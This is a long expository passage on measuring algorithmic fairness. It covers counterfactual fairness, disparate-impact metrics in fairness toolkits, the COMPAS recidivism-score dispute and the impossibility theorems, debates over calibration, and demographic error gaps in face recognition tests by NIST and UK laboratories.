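To tell such cases apart, an auditor needs assumptions about what causes what. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed writing these down as a causal model, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. One of their examples is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents:

```
Race --> Red car <-- Aggressive driving --> Accidents
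```

In a hypothetical world, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will therefore overcharge members of that race, even if it never asks about race.

A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

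P(Ŷ(G←a) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(G←a′) = y | X = x, G = a)

Here a is the person's actual group, a′ is any other group, and X is the rest of the recorded data. G←a′ means setting the group to a′ in the model and recalculating everything that depends on it.

Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is X = G + U, where G is 1 for drivers of the race that prefers red cars and 0 for other drivers, and U is the driver's aggressiveness.

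1. Infer the hidden cause from the data. A driver with G = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2.
2. Change the group to G = 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate the rest, which gives X = 2.

An insurer that charges $100 × X would charge this driver $300 in the real world and $200 in the imagined one, so its price is unfair. A price of $100 × U is fair because it is $200 in both. But the insurer needs to know the driver's race to work out U, so it could not set the fair price if race were hidden from it.

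A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that the protected trait does not affect. Such factors can be hard to find. Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades, and judged that race and sex affected every available measure, including the entrance test. They therefore estimated a hidden "knowledge" variable that they assumed was independent of race and sex. The root mean square prediction error rose from 0.873 with all the data to 0.929 with knowledge alone. A second fair model, which made stronger assumptions, had an error of 0.918.

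These figures measure how much accuracy was lost, but they don't show that the predictions were fair, because the researchers assumed their own diagram was correct when they checked fairness. They acknowledged that such assumptions generally can't be tested, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

Counterfactual fairness is also closely related to an older definition, demographic parity. If a prediction depends only on hidden factors that are independent of group, as in the insurance example, its distribution is the same in every group, so it also satisfies demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) examines this relationship.

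### Whether race or sex can be switched

Some critics reject the idea of changing a person's race or sex in a model while leaving the rest of the person intact. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) uses the Berkeley admissions data as an example. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to department choice, which in turn affects admission. It assumes that one could change either link without affecting the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society. On this view, if society did not steer women towards certain subjects, being a woman would itself mean something different, so sex is not a separate attribute that can be changed in the model.

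Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which imagined person should serve as the comparison. For example, the claim that a Latina applicant called Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina can be true of one imagined Nora and false of another. One might have the same job and address, while another might have grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to different schools. Someone has to decide which is similar enough to the real Nora, which again requires choosing a similarity measure.

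Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They treated a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. For instance, researchers can change how employers perceive an applicant's race by swapping the names on job applications. They also argued that denying that race can be a cause makes it hard to say that racial unfairness is real.

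The reply is convincing for experiments with names, where the change is definite and happens just before the decision. It is weaker for the law school model, which has to estimate the test scores and grades a student would have earned after a lifetime as a member of another race, and no experiment could check that estimate.

### From screening rule to software

Most practitioners met these ideas through toolkits, software packages that compute fairness metrics for a model. Many of the kits offer a metric called "disparate impact" or something similar. Watkins and colleagues trace it to Feldman's definition, under which a dataset has disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is at most 80% of the majority's. They argue that this turned a limited screening rule into a general definition through several changes:

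- The federal guidelines treat a low ratio as evidence, but the metric treats it as disparate impact itself.
- The guidelines cover employment, but the metric applies to any decision.
- The guidelines compare every group with the most selected one, but the metric compares a minority with the majority.

Comparing each group with the majority, instead of with the group that has the highest selection rate, can reverse a result. Suppose an employer selects 60% of the majority, 80% of a second group and 50% of a third. The third group's rate is 0.83 times the majority's, which passes, but 0.63 times the second group's, which fails. Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing the lowest rate by the highest, which would correct this error but not the others.

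They examined seven kits in February 2022.

| Kit | Downloads | Name of the metric | Suggests 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 391,898 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 178,736 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Impact parity | Yes |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,159 | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Einstein (Salesforce) | Not available | Disparate impact | Yes |
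| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (FairPlay) | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Aequitas applied the 80% threshold to other metrics, including false positive rates, although the guidelines provide no basis for doing so. Leaving the threshold out of a toolkit did not always keep users from applying it. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who saw no threshold in Fairlearn and used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360.

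Their legal argument is sound, since a court also considers the comparison population, statistical significance and the employer's justification. The download counts show how widely the kits had spread, but not how many users mistook the ratio for a legal finding. Feldman and colleagues had written that disparate impact is not illegal in itself and that their definition ignores statistical significance, but later software omitted some of these warnings.

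Several kits also include Feldman's repair method as a "disparate impact remover", a name that Watkins and colleagues criticize for implying that editing data until the ratio passes removes the discrimination. One of the *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, wrongly describes the method as changing the labels. It changes the other data and leaves the labels alone.

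Briscoe and Gebremedhin tried to bring the metric closer to the law with the Objective Fairness Index, which compares how far each group's selection rate exceeds its base rate. In terms of the confusion matrix, for groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the index is:

OFI = (FP₁ − FN₁)/n₁ − (FP₂ − FN₂)/n₂

Unlike the impact ratio, the index is defined when an employer selects nobody. In an example based on *Ricci*, an employer discards a test that 1 of 6 candidates in one group and 7 of 18 in another deserved to pass, and promotes nobody. The index is 0.22 in favour of the first group, while the ratio is zero divided by zero. If each group gains one more qualified candidate and the employer promotes both of them, the ratio becomes 2.71, while the index rises only to 0.23.

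The two measures can also give conflicting results on real data. Briscoe and Gebremedhin trained a simple model to predict employment from 393,236 census records from Georgia. The model appeared to favour Pacific Islanders in seven of eight comparisons with other groups when measured by the impact ratio, but in only two when measured by the index.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin allow the index a tolerance of up to 0.3 in either direction, which has no basis in law. They derived it from the spread of the index across all possible confusion matrices. They advise a stricter limit where better predictions are expected, but a limit of 0.3 would not flag their own *Ricci* example. Opposite mistakes also cancel out in the index. An employer who rejects 100 qualified members of a group and hires 100 unqualified ones gets a zero for that group, the same as an employer who makes no mistakes.

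## The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility results, 2016 onward

In May 2016 the American news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score widely used by courts, was biased against Black defendants. The score, made by a company named Northpointe, predicts whether a person will reoffend from a questionnaire about such things as earlier arrests, employment, housing, drug use and friends' criminal behaviour, but not race. Judges in several states consult it when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct, and within months several researchers had proved that such a conflict is almost unavoidable.

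### ProPublica's study

Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and two colleagues obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe wrote in its guide for practitioners that supervision agencies pay more attention to people with those scores.

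The label was a new arrest within two years, an imperfect sign of a new crime. The reporters matched people to county records by name and date of birth, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They checked a random sample of 400 matches and found that 3.75% were wrong. They had what they took to be a full two years of records for 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

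| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
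| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

The charge of bias is based on the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. Even with a stricter cutoff, where only scores of 8 or more count as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rate is 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

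ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. For a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge, with no earlier offences and no later arrest, the coefficients imply a 26% chance of such a score if he is Black and 18% if he is white. This is weaker evidence than the error rates, because the regression left out the answers to COMPAS questions about jobs and housing, which may explain some of the gap.

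### Northpointe's reply and the corrected data

In July 2016 three Northpointe researchers answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong metric. They looked instead at the share of defendants rated risky who were not arrested again. In ProPublica's data, this was 37% for Black defendants with a medium or high score and 41% for white ones, so by this measure the error rate was, if anything, slightly higher for white defendants. Anthony Flores and two co-authors added that COMPAS was calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again about equally often.

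"Equally predictive" is a fair but inexact summary. By the two-sample test that courts use, the gap between 63% and 59% is just under two standard deviations, so it could be chance. Among people with low scores, about 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, a difference of 3.7 standard deviations, which is harder to attribute to chance. Calibrated scores can produce such a gap if one group's low scores lie closer to the cutoff, and white defendants' scores in Broward County clustered at the bottom of the scale.

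Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which the county had scored people and found a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. Without them, the base rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive value falls from 63% to 55% and from 59% to 49%, respectively.

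The false positive rates do not change, because they involve only people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates hardly change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's looks slightly weaker, since the gap in positive predictive value grows from four percentage points to six, or about 2.7 standard deviations. But that gap still disadvantages white defendants, so it does not support ProPublica's charge.

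By then the COMPAS dataset had become a standard test bed for new fairness methods, though it is poorly suited to that role. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists redundant variables among the dataset's faults, along with the label and the problem Barenstein found. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) cites further objections from Bao and colleagues, including errors in the recorded race of defendants, and presents its own COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work.

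### The identity behind the conflict

Both sides computed their rates from the same eight counts, and one equation connects those rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) stated the equation during the dispute. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its positive predictive value.

1. True positives make up a share p × TPR of the group.
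2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV.
3. False positives therefore make up a share p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group.
4. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of people with a negative label, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the hiring example, group A has a base rate of 0.5 and a PPV of 0.8, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Group B has a base rate of 0.2 and a PPV of 0.5, so its false positive rate is also 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. For the people selected from B to be qualified as often as those selected from A, B's PPV must rise to 0.8. If B's true positive rate stays at 0.8, its false positive rate must then fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The number of unqualified applicants selected from B falls from 160 to 40, and unqualified applicants from A become four times as likely to get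 a job as those from B.

The employer also could not reach a PPV of 0.8 for B while keeping B's false positive rate at 0.2. Even if it selected every qualified member of B, the PPV would be only 0.56.

By the same equation, different base rates made some imbalance in COMPAS's error rates unavoidable, but they did not determine its exact size. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. If both groups had had the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the Black false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.91, because the higher true positive rate for Black defendants raised it by more than their slightly higher PPV lowered it.

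### What the theorems prove

Under Chouldechova's theorem, a yes-or-no test that has the same PPV for two groups with different base rates cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates for those groups. The one exception is a test that never flags anyone wrongly, for which PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

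A designer can still choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova worked through the options on the Broward data. Keeping PPV equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would raise the Black false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. If PPV were allowed to differ and Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, the identity implies that PPV would be 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A smaller difference in PPV would bring the error rates closer without making them equal, and Chouldechova thought this might be the best option, at least in some cases.

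Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered strict calibration (a score equals the chance of a positive label), balance for the positive class, and balance for the negative class. These three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. Darlington's 1971 result for correlations had the same two exceptions.

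The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores of everyone in a group add up to the number of people with a positive label. Let y be the average score of the positives and x that of the negatives. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives. For group A, with a base rate of 0.5, x = 1 − y. For group B, with a base rate of 0.2, x = (1 − y)/4. If positives average 0.8 in both groups, negatives average 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B. The two lines meet only at y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a parole officer's intuitive judgments as much as to software.

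Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that calibration can coexist with one of the two balance conditions but not both, as *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) recounts. The equation shows this, because if either x or y is the same for both groups, the other must differ.

Real scores never meet any of the conditions exactly, so the approximate version of the result matters more in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if all three conditions hold to within a small error, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The smaller the error, the closer they must be to equal or perfect. Allowing small errors therefore doesn't remove the conflict, but not every conflict is severe. Suppose positives have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. With base rates of 45% and 40%, calibration requires average scores of 0.33 and 0.27 for the negatives,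 a gap many auditors would tolerate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, those averages are 0.40 and 0.10.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration and equal error rates are compatible, so the common summary of the theorems as a clash between the two is not quite right. In the hiring example, the 500 people selected from A could have a score of 0.8 and the 500 rejected a score of 0.2, while in B the 320 selected have a score of 0.5 and the 680 rejected a score of 0.059. The scores are calibrated because each one matches the share of people with that score who are qualified, and a single cutoff of 0.4 produces equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Predictive parity fails (0.8 against 0.5), and so does the balance of average scores. An auditor who finds calibrated scores and unequal error rates therefore can't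 assume that calibration made the unequal error rates unavoidable.

### Is calibration the only requirement?

One response to the theorems is that fairness never required some of the conflicting criteria. Hedden (2021) argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with a thought experiment. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict who will flip heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No method could predict better, and this one does not use the room, so it seems to treat nobody unfairly because of their room.

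Now suppose room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, and room B holds 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly their labelled rates, half the people in each room flip heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
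| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score of heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria, and all but calibration fail here, including every one in the table. If a perfectly fair method can violate a criterion, the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. The failures come from infra-marginality, since the coins in room A are mostly easy to call and those in room B are close calls.

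This argument is logically hard to fault, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and no influence on anyone's coin. Someone could still hold a narrower claim, that error rates must be equal for groups whose past treatment shaped the facts that go into the score. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarizes a reply written with three colleagues, objects that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden also limits the argument to the prediction itself. A fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision, and Hedden allows that a failed criterion may be some evidence that something else is wrong.

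Defenders of calibration usually argue that a calibrated score "means the same thing" regardless of a person's group. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024, revised 2025), Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and that calibration in one group does not guarantee calibration in the others. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group containing exactly the people it gets wrong.

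COMPAS illustrates what philosophers call the reference class problem. It was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica estimated that 61% of the men with high scores reoffended within two years, but only 48% of the women. A Black woman's high score therefore suggests one risk of reoffending if she is grouped by race and another if she is grouped by sex, and calibration by race gives no reason to prefer the first.

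Hu is right that calibration cannot tell a judge what a score means for an individual defendant. The argument is weaker against a more modest use of the metric, which is to check whether judges would have reason to interpret a score of 7 differently for Black and white defendants. That is worth knowing, and an auditor can find out by measuring calibration by race. But the auditor has to explain why race was the group to check, and the finding applies only to race.

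In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is required even in that sense. In ordinary hiring, nobody thinks a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should be different. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) are more conciliatory and define a weaker condition, Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. If Spanning captures what people wanted from calibration, the conflict is less deep than it looked, but whether it does is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

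### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides were answering different questions. Northpointe's metric, predictive parity, concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while ProPublica's concerns how the score treated people, given what they went on to do. In Hellman's view, fairness is mostly about how people are treated, so predictive parity is the wrong way to measure it.

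Suppose a professor sets an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether the men are worse off depends on the direction of the errors. If the exam often gives unprepared men good grades, those errors are in their favour.

Hellman herself favors comparing groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate. Societies set this balance on purpose. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security searches thousands of harmless passengers to avoid missing one attacker. If a jury could convict Black defendants on the balance of probabilities but white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt, people would call it discrimination, and Hellman thinks a different balance of errors for each race looks like discrimination too. In the Broward data, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5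 for white defendants.

The analogy has a flaw, which Hellman concedes. A standard of proof applies to people against whom there is equal evidence, but error rates are calculated over everyone and change with the mix of strong and weak cases. COMPAS used the same cutoff for both races and still produced ratios of 1.6 and 0.5. Hedden's rooms have ratios of 3 and 1 with no apparent unfairness. Hellman therefore claims only that unequal ratios are a reason for suspicion, because the data may reflect biased policing or the score may compound an earlier injustice. The coin example does not refute this weaker claim, which is also more useful to auditors because they can investigate those possible causes next.

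Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, which reduces both kinds of error. Improving accuracy may require using race. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among white people but not among Black people, a score that ignores race will treat it as a sign of higher risk in both groups.

### The case against parity metrics

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel go further and argue that enforcing parity can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the abstract of a talk on their 2018 paper, Goel sorts fairness definitions into three kinds and finds fault with each.

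The first kind forbids the use of protected traits such as sex. In the COMPAS data, a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, which will keep some women in jail. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The second kind requires equal error rates, which a county could achieve in bad ways. Suppose the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,640 Black people who posed no danger, and all of them had received low scores and had no further arrests. The Black false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 23%, the same as the white rate, even though COMPAS had not changed and the county had wronged 1,640 people. A county could instead raise the cutoff for Black defendants. On Chouldechova's figures, if it matched the white false positive rate while keeping PPV equal, about 800 more Black defendants who were later rearrested would have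 received low scores. If their victims were mostly Black too, the policy would help some Black people and harm others.

Goel's third target is calibration, which is desirable but easy to satisfy while treating people badly. For example, a lender might know from applicants' incomes exactly who will repay, but use the incomes to score only one group. It gives everyone in the other group, half of whom would repay, a score of 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but if loans require a score of 0.6, nobody in the second group gets one.

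Goel concludes that it is often better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people of similar risk alike, even though this will usually violate the first two kinds of definition. The examples show that parity is a poor target for designers, but not that auditors can ignore it. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives everyone above the cutoff a longer sentence. She proved that the average extra punishment for Black people who would not reoffend, compared with white people who would not, equals the added sentence times the gap in false positive rates. If the added sentence is 12 months, the Broward rates imply an average of about two and a half extra months, which anyone who judges the policy by its consequences has to count.

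They must also decide whose consequences count. Hellman notes that the comparison can cover only the people who receive scores or everyone the practice affects, such as crime victims. A wider comparison may favour a stricter cutoff, but error rates don't show how much weight to give a victim relative to a harmless person in jail. Treating equal risks equally also assumes that the score measures risk and not police attention, and Goel acknowledges that ensuring this takes considerable effort.

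All these arguments compare one group with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones, which concern what a person is owed regardless of how others are treated. By ProPublica's count, COMPAS was wrong about 35% of all defendants. A county could close the gap in false positive rates by giving high scores to several hundred more white defendants who would not reoffend, but each of them would then have a non-comparative complaint.

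## Who is in the test population: face recognition and subgroups, 2018 to 2026

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about metrics computed on the same defendants, whereas much of the argument about face recognition has been about whose faces to test. A developer can correctly report high accuracy on a test set that contains few dark-skinned women, but that figure is weak evidence of how well the software works for dark-skinned women.

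### Gender Shades

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they first looked at who was in two existing test sets. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% in Adience. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% in IJB-A and 41.6% in Adience.

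They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high proportion of women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the skin colour range. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. They inferred sex from names, titles and appearance, and recorded only male or female because the programs used only those two labels.

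| | Share of test set | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper calls these error rates 1 − PPV, but they fit its other figures only if they are the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong.

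Darker women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Breaking the results down by gender or skin tone alone hides part of this disparity. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker people, but 34.7% for darker women.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people in the test set. If the test set had IJB-A's mix and the error rate for each group stayed the same, IBM's overall error rate would be 5.1% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's would be 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

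Poor photographs could have explained the gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, which had good-quality portraits and the widest range of skin types. Error rates for darker women were still 24% to 36%. This is good evidence that differences between the countries' photos were not the main cause, but it doesn't prove that skin colour was. Facial shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data could have the same effect. Some of the South African groups were also very small. None of the programs made a mistake on the 27 lighter women, but with so few people, the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

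### The 2019 re-test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three programs and added two from companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The three original companies had all released updates within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program had an error rate of 8.7% overall and 31.4% for darker women. The rates for Kairos's program were 6.6% and 22.5%.

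Publicity probably prompted the companies to act, since the two that had received none did much worse. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because by then the companies knew which faces the auditors would use.

Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognizing who the person is, and that the researchers had not used the latest version of its software. The first objection is correct, so *Gender Shades* cannot show how often police software picks out the wrong person. The second is weaker because customers also use old versions. Six years later, Cognitec made a similar complaint about a test of its software for Britain's Police National Database. The police were still using version 5.5, although the company was on version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

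### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match links photos of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photos of the same person. A false match may unlock a phone for a stranger, while a false non-match locks out its owner.

In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's study of both errors, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photos. Only the police mugshots came with race labels. For the other photos, NIST used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

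False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks newer algorithms, explains why. False non-matches depend heavily on the photo, so better lighting or a properly aimed camera can reduce them. False matches occur even with excellent photos if an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. A single threshold then produces more false matches for the group with higher scores. The scores can differ this way when the training data included few people from that group.

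Results also varied greatly between algorithms. Price (2019) reported in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that, in searches of 1.6 million mugshots, many algorithms produced more false positives for African American women, but some did not. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Two groups friendly to the industry stressed this variation. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* counted six suppliers whose false positive rates had no detectable gaps. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology think tank ITIF, noted that anyone may submit an algorithm and that the worst ones missed up to 99% of true matches. Both groups were right that gaps are not inevitable, but Grother found them in most of the algorithms studied, so a buyer cannot assume that a product has none.

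False match rates depend on which pairs of people are compared, as well as on who is in the test population. NIST measures false matches between strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are more likely to look alike than strangers picked at random. Random pairs would give lower false match rates and could hide an algorithm's tendency to confuse members of a particular group with one another.

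NIST divides people into 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes) and publishes several summaries of how much their error rates differ. The same gap can look large or small depending on the summary. Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The worst rate is 16 times the best, 4 times the geometric mean and 2.6 times the ordinary average. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps between groups remained even as the top-ranked algorithms changed.

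### Match thresholds in British police tests

British police use the Police National Database to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that runs these searches, using photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold on the match score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But it also returned candidates when the person was not in the database, and all of those were wrong. A threshold removes weak candidates, and its level determines the size of the gap between groups.

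| Threshold | Correct matches found | False positives: Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between Black and white women's false positive rates grows from about 10 percentage points to 57, but the ratio between them shrinks from about 99 to 5. Newspapers reported the ratio of almost 100, which is imprecise because the white women's rate of 0.1% represents roughly one false positive in 800 searches. A second would have halved the ratio. The gap, however, appears at every threshold from 0.80 down and is far too large to be due to chance.

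At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the false negative rates now differ between groups. The software finds 99% of the Asian men who are in the database and only 83% of the Black men.

Police leaders knew about the bias before the test became public. Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that the National Police Chiefs' Council had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained of losing leads. Council documents showed that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost matches may have been false, but the figures don't separate false matches from true ones.

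The government has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found no errors of either kind, for any group, at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Gaps between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Idemia's algorithm did better than Cognitec's on the same photos, but the photos were mostly clear and well posed. Blurred images from security cameras would shift the scores, and the error-free range might shrink or vanish.

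### Live recognition in Essex

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software used by Essex Police on video of the 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory counted the software as equitable if any statistically significant gap was too small to matter in practice. As a benchmark, it used a police guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people.

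At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 180,000 names, the false alert rate was 26.7 per 1,000 for Black women and 5.2 per 1,000 overall. The laboratory assumed that a list one tenth as long would produce one tenth as many false alerts. On that assumption, the rate for Black women would be 2.7 per 1,000 with 18,000 names, which fails, and 0.27 per 1,000 with 1,800 names, which passes. The same software, tested on the same people at the same threshold, can therefore pass or fail depending on the length of the list.

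At a threshold of 55, which Essex uses, the software passed because the gaps between groups were not statistically significant. There were only seven false alerts, and the published rates imply that five of them came from one Black woman. Under this standard, software passes more easily when the test is small, because gaps in small tests are rarely significant.

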